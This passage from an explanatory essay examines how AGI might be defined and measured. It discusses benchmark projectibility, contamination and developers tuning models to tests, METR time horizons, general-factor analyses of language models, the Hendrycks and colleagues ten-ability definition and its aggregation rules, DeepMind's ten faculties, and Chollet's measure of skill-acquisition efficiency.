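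This method works because a customer service desk has a fixed set of tools, but no comparable set exists for everything people do. Even at the desk, two tasks may require the same tools but very different judgement, as when one customer wants a routine refund and another is lying about a bereavement.

### When does success support a wider conclusion?

Even broad coverage would leave open how far success extends beyond the tested cases. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, approaches this through a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", a word Goodman invented for things that are green if first examined before some future date and blue otherwise. The two descriptions fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Goodman called a description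 "projectible" if we can justifiably extend it from observed cases to new ones.

Benchmark scores have the same ambiguity. Suppose a model does well on legal questions that come with all the relevant documents. It may be good at legal reasoning in general, at answering questions from supplied documents, or at recognising questions like those in familiar textbooks. All three explanations fit its score, but they imply different performance on a client's request that requires the model to find current law itself. We could not tell which is right by testing the model on a thousand more questions with documents attached.

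Reynolds treats projectibility as a property of a particular inference, not of a benchmark. The same score may strongly support a claim about further questions of the same type but barely support one about professional work. He wants evaluators to record five things for both the evidence and the claim they infer from it: the system, the cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. If any of these differs between the two, the evaluator needs separate evidence that the difference doesn't matter. This could come from sampling the new cases directly, varying a suspect condition on purpose, repeating the study elsewhere, or knowing enough about the subject to tell which differences are important.

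Two sound results may also fail to support a conclusion that combines them. In Reynolds's example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the documents, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in a related product's drafts. These results don't show that nearly all the reviewed drafts are sound, because the product could omit a decisive case from a fifth of them without inventing anything, and neither study would have detected it. Companies made a similar inference when they advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools searched reliable databases. Researchers later found hallucinations in the answers to more than 17% of queries to two of the leading tools.

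On this argument, adding subjects to an AGI test doesn't by itself show that a system that passes is general. A system that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning may be generally capable, or it may just be good at short, self-contained problems in familiar formats. The second explanation is far less contrived than "grue". For example, GPT-5.2's success on GDPval was a very poor guide to its performance on the Remote Labor Index.

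Goodman's riddle applies to every inference from experience, including the inference that all copper conducts electricity, so it gives no special reason to distrust benchmarks. It can still help in choosing tasks. Fifty tasks on which rival explanations of a system's scores predict different results are more informative than 5,000 on which they predict the same results.

### Training towards the test

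A sample of tasks also has to be independent of the system under test. AI developers know which benchmarks their customers and rivals will look at, so they can tune their systems to those benchmarks, a problem pollsters don't face because voters don't study the questionnaire beforehand.

The simplest problem is contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data. The model may then score well by remembering answers. Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 report that it had trained the model on material from GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems that researchers also use as tests.

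Developers can get a similar effect without copying any questions, by training a model on problems that closely resemble those on the test. Branford and Kraft report suspicions of this kind about SWE-bench, a test in which models fix faults in real software. Such training does improve the model at similar problems, but a higher score does not justify assuming that it has improved equally at the rest of the task space, as it might have if the model had not been trained for the test.

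Choosing the model that scores best on a test also tends to overstate its ability. If 20 versions of a model would each pass half of all tasks of some kind, and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 59% on average on a test of 100 such tasks. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the company had "fudged a little bit" with Llama 4 in 2025 by using different models for different benchmarks. Adding up those scores would not have measured the ability of any single model.

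The usual way to prevent memorisation is to keep the tasks secret, but secrecy can depend on trust. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and had only a verbal agreement with its creators not to train on it, according to Branford and Kraft. Testing can also expose the tasks, because whoever hosts a model receives the questions. When METR tests an open-weight model on private tasks, it looks for a host that keeps no data, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

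Keeping a convenience sample of tasks secret doesn't make it representative. Secret tasks can also be too similar to ones developers have already seen. If they have seen nine variants of a template, the tenth will be largely familiar, so Reynolds recommends keeping whole templates or whole families of tasks out of development. ARC-AGI uses unfamiliar puzzles for the same reason.

### Levels of AGI and the living benchmark

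Another response is to keep adding tasks. Morris and colleagues call for a "living benchmark", with an agreed procedure for generating new tasks, as part of a scheme that grades systems by performance and by generality. Its percentiles are those of skilled adults:

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | an unskilled human, or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
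| Competent | 50th percentile | Siri | none |
| Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile | AlphaGo | none |
| Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold | none |

These levels replace a single yes-or-no verdict with several, and a system can be Expert at some tasks and Emerging at others. But a general system must reach a level on "most" cognitive tasks to earn it, and Morris and colleagues don't list those tasks. They say they don't propose a benchmark because building one is so complex and should involve many organisations and disciplines. They want tests of language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skill and creativity, along with the ability to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help.

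They also decline to set the share of tasks that a system must pass. They expect it to be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100%, since individual people don't perform consistently across all tasks either. This is much stricter than the "most" in their definition of the levels.

Morris and colleagues rely partly on a search for failures instead of a complete list of tasks. A tester can show that a system falls short of a level by finding tasks that people can typically do but the system can't do adequately. Morris and colleagues would treat a system as general for practical purposes if it passes most of the benchmark, including tasks that testers keep adding, because any remaining failures would at some point be too specialised or unusual to matter.

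Deliberately searching for failures can expose weaknesses that random sampling misses. Testers who suspect that a system can't handle emergencies will test emergencies directly, whereas 300 random tasks may include none. But a search doesn't give a failure rate. Ten failures could be the only ten in existence or the first ten of a million, and a search that finds none may have missed failures the testers didn't think to look for. An evaluator would do well to use both methods and report the results separately.

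The scheme has five levels of performance above "No AI" but only two grades of generality, narrow and general. In a 2025 paper on classifying AI agents, the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed finer grades. They rate generality separately from autonomy, effectiveness and the complexity of an agent's goals, with intermediate steps between a system built for one task and one with human breadth. An evaluator can then describe a system that can do every task in a law office but none of the tasks in a kitchen. They don't specify how many tasks make up a step, so the evaluator still has to decide which ones count.

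### Ordering tasks by the time people need

If tasks could be arranged along a single scale, evaluators might only need to find how far along it a system can get. In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed such a scale, based on time. He called a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each one. For example, a one-second AGI would have to recognise objects in pictures, a one-hour AGI would have to sit exams and write short articles, and a one-month AGI would have to run large projects or make scientific discoveries.

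Ngo's definition turns a single threshold into a series of milestones, which helps track progress. But it keeps the phrase "most cognitive tasks", so it still requires a list of the relevant tasks at every value of *t*. Cookery, statistics and marriage counselling all include one-hour tasks, for example, and a system may pass some kinds and fail others.

METR has turned a related idea into a measurement. Its staff estimate how long a skilled person takes over each task in a suite, then fit a curve to each model's successes and failures. In a simplified form, the curve gives the chance of success on a task of human length *t* as

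*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model should succeed half the time. With *k* = 1 and a horizon of eight hours, a model would succeed 80% of the time on two-hour tasks. The horizon has nothing to do with how long the model itself works, and METR reports that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

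A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks whose length matches its 50% time horizon. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two and a quarter hours, the model always passed around a third of the tasks near that length, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest, so something besides length was affecting its success.

In the original data, which covered 2019 to 2025, the reported horizons doubled about every seven months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

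The figures for the best models are imprecise. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the suite. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

Adding tasks is the obvious solution, but it can change the estimates for models already tested. In January 2026, METR's suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of older models. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Changes to the testing software and chance explain part of this, but METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, a natural result of updating the suite without "a rigid selection criteria". People had attempted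 only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, so the durations of most of the longest tasks were estimates.

METR says its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can check the results. The people timed on these tasks lacked the background knowledge of an established employee, so an eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a newcomer than for a veteran. METR expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon were a week for one skill and ten minutes for another, a single average wouldn't describe either skill well.

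Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones: few tasks require the agent to use scarce resources efficiently, few punish mistakes, and none involves other agents. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. This conclusion is too strong, because lengthening horizons on checkable software tasks are evidence about at least one large kind of knowledge work. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an early version of METR's task suite had only about 14 tasks at a crucial range of lengths, many of them cybersecurity contests. Since descriptions of the tasks were public, a developer could have lengthened a model's horizon by training it on such contests.

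Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds much shorter horizons on real research work. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. Benchmarks usually lack this kind of evidence about criterion validity. But the internal data also have a selection problem, because employees choose which work to give an AI and may give it harder work as models improve.

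METR has since tried to test some of what it had left out. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that depend on judgement, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful.

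## Can a short list of mental abilities replace the list of tasks?

Psychologists faced a version of the enumeration problem long before AI researchers did, because they couldn't test people on everything. They found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a few hours of testing gives some idea of how a person will do on thousands of tasks not in the test. If the same were true of machines, a definition of AGI could list a few abilities instead of every task.

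### Why intelligence tests predict more than they test

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and a correlation near 0 means one set does little to predict the other. Among people, the average correlation between a wide range of mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50 (Ilić and Gignac, 2024, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*).

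Spearman proposed that a single variable, general intelligence or *g*, lies behind these correlations. In the simplest model, with all scores on a standard scale, a person's score on test *i* is

*x*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*g* + *e*ᵢ

Here *g* is the person's general level, the loading *λ*ᵢ measures how strongly the test depends on it, and *e*ᵢ covers everything specific to that test. If every loading is 0.7, the correlation between any two tests is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, close to the observed figure. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations. In human samples, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in scores.

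Suppose any two tests correlate at 0.5, including tests that nobody has given yet. One test then predicts a new one with a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten tests predicts it with a correlation of 0.67, and the average of an unlimited number would reach only 0.71. A modest set of tests, which psychologists call a battery, therefore predicts a new test almost as well as an unlimited number would, but at least half of the variation in scores on the new test remains unexplained.

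The choice of tests also matters little. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which different test batteries that psychologists had put together independently gave *g* scores that correlated above 0.95. Two committees with different lists of tests would thus have ranked people in almost the same order. A task-based definition of AGI needs this kind of agreement between lists but lacks it. People's *g* scores also help predict their education, job performance and health.

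Once *g* is accounted for, the remaining variation falls into clusters. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges mental abilities in three levels. The top level is *g*. The middle level has about 16 broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), short-term memory and processing speed. The bottom level has dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction and spatial scanning. Most major intelligence tests now follow this scheme.

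Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is a real thing in the mind. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests correlate because each draws on many small processes, some of which they share. A more recent account holds that abilities help each other develop during childhood. If either of the last two accounts is right, *g* is a useful summary of the correlations but doesn't cause them. The cause hardly matters for predicting how people will do, as long as the correlations hold. But it matters a great deal for machines, because nobody can assume the correlations will hold in them without knowing what produces them.

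Factor analysis also works only on differences between people, so an ability that nearly everyone has to the same degree contributes almost nothing to the correlations, however much people depend on it. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new lasting memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953, but he still scored above average on a standard intelligence test.

### Ten abilities worth 10% each

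In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) turned CHC theory into a test for machines. They define AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. They divide that adult's thinking into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | Example | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
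| Reading and writing | finding the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solving an algebra or calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | adding a number to a list, then reversing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recalling an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | listing many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
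| Visual processing | recognising a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | transcribing a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | drawing circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability's ten points are divided among narrower abilities. For on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) two each, and planning and adaptation one each. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation, for a total of seven out of ten.

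Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples instead of fixing a set of questions, and they let anyone grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. They suggest rephrasing questions in case a developer has trained a model on similar ones. This makes the definition harder to game than a published benchmark, but two graders may reach different totals, which they accept. The ten abilities don't replace the list of tasks, because a system earns its points by solving tasks under each heading. Someone still has to decide which tasks show that it can plan, or that it knows enough history.

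Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "well-educated adult" instead of measuring a group of people on the test. A score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested area, so many people with degrees would presumably fall short. The standard is still far below the combined knowledge of all educated people, and it leaves out specialist know-how. For that reason, they say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and that the score doesn't directly predict automation. They reserve the term "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

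That disclaimer is easy to forget when reading a percentage. GPT-5 scored 57% under this definition but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. These results are compatible because 57% is the share of points GPT-5 earned on a particular mark scheme, not the share of human tasks it could do. The score is also not a guide to current systems, since the definition's website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

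### Adding up an uneven profile

GPT-5's ten scores are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3, which add up to 57. A system that scored 5.7 on every ability would have the same total, but GPT-5 has a jagged profile, with full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. Whether the two are equally close to AGI depends on the aggregation rule, which combines the ten scores into one.

A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. A harmonic mean gives low scores even more weight, and the strictest rule takes the lowest score as the result. The table shows all four results as percentages, and adds an imaginary version of GPT-5 that scores 3 instead of 0 for memory storage.

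| Profile | Sum | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.7 for every ability | 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| GPT-5 with 3 for memory storage | 60 | 54 | 49 | 30 |

The hypothetical improvement in memory adds three points to the sum, but it accounts for nearly all of the system's progress towards AGI when progress is measured by the geometric mean.

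Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total score can mislead. A system that scored 90% but had no memory storage, they note, would have a form of "amnesia", so they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. That comparison fits poorly with their scoring rule, under which the complete absence of one ability lowers the total by at most ten points.

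Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that addition lets a strength in one ability make up for a serious weakness in another. His alternative uses a family of averages. For scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀,

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and it is the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 because no single degree of strictness is obviously right. Under this method, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

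A zero makes *M*ₚ zero for half of that range, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one part in a million. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 (working from a total of 58%, one point above the published figure), but it would be zero without the floor. A floor of 1% would have given about 39%, and a floor of one part in a trillion about 4%. The 24% depends much less on the floor, and would be roughly 22% without it.

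As evidence for the measure, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is much closer than 58% to the model's scores of 10 to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect percentages on two unrelated scales to match.

The stricter rules capture something that addition misses, but they assume that every ability on the list is indispensable, which isn't true even of people. A law professor blind from birth could score zero for visual processing and therefore have a geometric mean of zero, but nobody would conclude that the professor lacks general intelligence. The strict rules also depend on how finely the list divides abilities. When Fourati applies a geometric mean within each ability as well, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19%, and its auditory processing score falls from 60% to almost nothing because the model got no marks for rhythm,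 musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. If evaluators split abilities finely enough, nearly every system and many people would have a zero somewhere.

Another option is to keep the sum but change the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that equal weighting is a strong claim because it treats slowness as being as serious as an inability to retain anything, even though a slow system can still learn and build on its experience. He proposes weights that combine each ability's loading on human *g* with a judgement about which other abilities depend on it. His illustrative weights range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed.

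Applied to the published scores, those weights raise GPT-5 from 57% to about 64% and GPT-4 from 27% to about 30%. They also reduce the weight of memory storage from 10% to 7%, so a system loses fewer points for the failure that Reynolds uses to argue for the change. The problem seems to come from the human data, because loadings on *g* measure how closely an ability varies with the others among people, not how badly a mind would do without it. Reynolds calls the weights provisional and would revise them by weakening one ability in an AI system and measuring the effect on the rest. Such experiments, which researchers can't ethically run on people, would be much better evidence.

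Reynolds also objects to testing a system only once. If a model scores 70% on reasoning problems today and 30% on similar ones tomorrow, the first score describes its ability poorly. He suggests three further measures: whether the pattern of strengths and weaknesses persists when conditions change, whether the system retains what evaluators teach it across sessions, and whether it corrects its own mistakes over repeated attempts. The first measure relies on correlations, so it would stay perfect even if every score fell by half. Evaluators would therefore also have to report the scores themselves.

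### Does a notebook count as memory?

GPT-5's zero for memory storage depends on a rule that external tools don't count as part of the system. Graders turn these tools off for the memory tests because Hendrycks and colleagues regard certain uses of them as "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover up a weakness. One example is relying on the context window, the text that a model can take in at once. A user can paste in an entire software project each time instead of relying on the model to remember it. This takes a lot of computation, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it fails for work that builds up over days or weeks. Their other example is a model that looks facts up because it can't reliably recall what it learned in training. A search engine can't supply private experiences that nobody has stored.

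Critics can reply that this rule builds a human design into the definition. Krakauer compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write anything down. Much of what people can do depends on writing, mathematical notation and institutions, which developed long after the human brain had largely reached its present form.

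The boundary between a genuine ability and a contortion is also hard to draw. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that genuine long-term memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A file of such adjustments would then count as memory, but a file of written notes on the same disk would not. Step-by-step reasoning in words could equally be called a contortion, since it uses skill with language to compensate for weak unaided logic, yet they tested GPT-5 in a mode that can reason this way before answering. Under their rule, a system of several models that share notes could also fail to qualify as AGI, even if it did everything an educated adult can do.

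Turning tools off is still useful for diagnosis. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a history test taken with internet access, which would measure a system's ability to search and not its memory. An engineer trying to find out why a system fails needs to separate the two. For a definition of what a system can do, testing the behaviour that memory makes possible would be fairer. Evaluators could tell a system a client's preferences on Monday, let it keep its usual notes, give it unrelated work until Friday, and then check whether it still follows the preferences. A system that relied on a clumsy workaround would probably fail or run up a large bill. A system that passed at low cost would have what the user needs, whether or not it resembles human memory.

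### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

The March 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues is closer to this second approach. They describe what a system should accomplish, leave open how it does so, and prefer to test whole systems, including any built-in tools. Their list draws on neuroscience and studies of patients as well as test scores. Eight of their ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

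Burnell and colleagues' list differs considerably from the one Hendrycks and colleagues use, though both contain ten items and describe the human mind. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the marks, while Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Social cognition is one of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, but Hendrycks and colleagues give theory of mind only two marks out of 100 and scatter other social skills among general knowledge and vision. Disagreement about ten abilities is easier to manage than disagreement about thousands of tasks, but it could still change whether a system counts as AGI.

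Their protocol has three stages. Evaluators first test the system on private tasks that isolate each faculty. The tasks vary in format, and some are easy for people but hard for machines. An independent organisation audits both the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults then does the same tasks. Finally, evaluators calculate what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. They publish the ten percentages with margins of uncertainty and do not combine them into a total, so the aggregation problem arises only within each faculty.

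Burnell and colleagues interpret a score below the human median on any of the ten faculties as a sign that the system will struggle in at least some real situations. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many such situations. A system in the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but the researchers would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, since no practical sample captures everything people can do.

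The middle standard, beating the median on all ten faculties, is more demanding than it sounds. If the abilities were independent, 1 adult in 1,024 would meet it. Correlations between abilities raise that share, but if each pair correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, it would still be only one adult in eleven. By the same calculation, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would beat half of the sample on any one faculty but only about one person in eleven on all ten. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above every median as matching at least half of the sample, but this is guaranteed only for each faculty separately.

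So far Burnell and colleagues have only proposed a plan for measurement, and their profiles are of hypothetical systems. They acknowledge large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and note that many good benchmarks are public and therefore open to contamination. To help fill the gaps, Google launched a competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, with $200,000 in prizes for tests of those four faculties and of executive functions. Entries closed on April 16, 2026, with results due on June 1.

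They also acknowledge a more basic gap. A system that can't plan will probably struggle with long projects, but researchers have yet to show how scores on the ten faculties relate to performance on real tasks. Without that evidence, a profile describes little more than a system's results on the faculty tests. Reynolds warns in his later paper on benchmark inferences that even good evidence that a model can reason wouldn't show that a product built on it does professional work well.

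### Do AI models have a *g* factor?

Intelligence tests can predict so much about people because human abilities are correlated. To find out whether AI models' abilities are also correlated, researchers treat the models as test-takers and benchmarks as test items.

In the best-known early study, Ilić and Gignac collected the scores of 3,862 language models in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Scores on the 12 tests all correlated positively with one another, and the average correlation was 0.73, well above the figure for humans. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores.

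Below *g*, the machines' abilities did not appear to group as human abilities do. Ilić and Gignac chose tests to represent four broad CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. A statistical model with those four abilities gave impossible results, including negative variances. The model that fitted had a general factor and only one smaller factor, which combined reading with specialist knowledge. The tests were too narrow to prove that machines lack the human structure. None covered spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and two of them, health knowledge and miscellaneous knowledge, were practically duplicates, with scores that correlated at 0.98.

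Other studies have found different numbers of factors. An earlier one led by Burnell used 29 models and found three, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Its statistical fit fell below the usual standard in social science, as Burnell's team had expected with so few models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. It treats this partly as a defect of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. The correlations alone can't show whether a single factor reflects a general ability in the models or overlap between the benchmarks.

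Even a real general factor would not be AGI in the usual sense. A correlation depends on the order and spacing of scores, not their level, so it would stay the same if every model's scores were cut in half. Gignac and a colleague have proposed using "AGI" to mean the correlations themselves, as psychologists do with "general intelligence". By that definition, a group of weak models could show AGI as long as the models that did better on one task also did better on the others. Ilić and Gignac avoided the term for their own factor and left open whether it reflected intelligence or just achievement, meaning skills the models had acquired through extensive training.

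Models' scores can also rise together for ordinary reasons. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Newer AI models likewise tend to be better at everything than older ones, and larger models tend to be better than smaller ones. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, model size, measured by number of parameters, correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. Developers also train their models on much of the same internet text and try to improve on the same well-known benchmarks.

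Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time. He collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but most of the table was empty, and only 19 models had scores on all five main tests. One component, the weighted average that captures the most variation, accounted for 90% of the differences between those 19. It still accounted for 77% after he subtracted the general improvement over time, so newer models' lead over older ones explains only part of the pattern. Size and shared training methods might explain much of the rest, since models released in the same month can differ greatly in both.

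The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a drop in the share of variation that the main component accounted for. The share was 92% among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to specialisation, as some developers concentrated on code or on long chains of reasoning, and concludes that AI is not moving towards AGI in the psychologists' sense.

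That is a lot to infer from 14 models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores at random, about one shuffle in twenty gave a main component above 58%, so both periods show a real common factor. But the test doesn't establish that the factor weakened between them. Among the latest period's four models, he found hints of a second factor that his statistical checks could not confirm.

Krakauer also subtracts the main component and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. He infers that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But the five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the component, so what is left of each model's five scores must add up to about zero. That alone would make the average correlation close to −0.25, whatever the models are like. The pairs that stay positive, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science, are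 better evidence of distinct groups of skills.

For models built in similar ways, a few scores probably predict many others. The prediction is less reliable for a new kind of model, just as shoe size predicts vocabulary among children but not among adults. A developer who trains a model heavily on mathematics can raise its mathematics score without improving its other abilities, and that score will overstate how well the model does elsewhere.

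Factor analysis would also have missed the most striking result in *A Definition of AGI*, which is that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage. If every model in a sample scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary and so can't correlate with anything. The general factor can therefore be strong even when all the models lack the same ability. Hendrycks and colleagues found the gap because they tested for abilities identified in human psychology. A list of human abilities is a good guide to what people can do and a machine can't. But evaluators who use it to predict a machine's performance on untested tasks still have to check their predictions against real work, and check them again when developers change how they build their systems.

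## Does measuring the ability to learn remove the need for a list?

A profile of ten abilities records what a system can do when it is tested, but people who call humans general usually mean that humans can learn new skills. If generality is the ability to learn, evaluators may not need a list of skills. They can set tasks that neither the system nor its developers have prepared for, and measure how well the system learns them.

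Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, traces the idea to the founders of AI. Marvin Minsky described the field in 1968 as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy's goal, as later paraphrased, was for machines to do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". Minsky's description needs a list of tasks, but McCarthy's seems to need only a supply of unfamiliar ones.

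### Skill that developers can buy

When a person plays chess well, we can assume they had to learn it and could have learned many other things the same way. Chollet points out that this doesn't follow for a machine, because its developers can "buy" skill. They can build in knowledge of the task, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or supply enormous amounts of training data. With enough data, even a crude program could play a video game well. It could store millions of situations from the game with a good move for each, then look up the one closest to the current screen. More data would make it better at that game but at nothing else.

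Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. After training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, it beat top human players. Within days of the public getting access to it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, while a strong human player can often play a new character well on the first try.

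Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of what it knew beforehand, what it has experienced and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* · *θ* · Σ Pr(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

- *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and *ω* is the value an evaluator places on reaching it.
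- *C* is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and Pr(*C*) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to *θ*, so a system that sometimes fails to learn the task loses credit.
- *P* stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already contains before training.
- *E* stands for experience, the relevant new information that training offers. If a slow learner needs the same lesson five times, all five count.
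- *GD* is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the system's initial knowledge and the simplest answer to the training examples don't supply.

Suppose two systems reach the same level of skill at an unfamiliar card game. System A starts with little relevant knowledge and learns quickly. System B starts with much of the strategy built in by its developers and needs a lot of repetition to learn the rest. The figures below are invented, with *ω*, *θ* and the probability of success all set to 1.

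| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Priors, *P* | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Experience, *E* | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Generalisation difficulty, *GD* | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| *GD* / (*P* + *E*) | 1.5 | 0.17 |

A card tournament would rank the two as equals, but by Chollet's measure A is nine times as intelligent. Nobody can compute the measure exactly, because *P*, *E* and *GD* all rely on Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's formula does. Chollet doesn't present it as the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

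### Coloured grids

Chollet published the definition together with a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might complete a symmetrical pattern, or extend a diagonal line so that it bounces off a red obstacle. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid. The tasks are meant to require only what psychologists think people are born with, such as a grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Each task is unique, so memorising the answer to one should not help with another.

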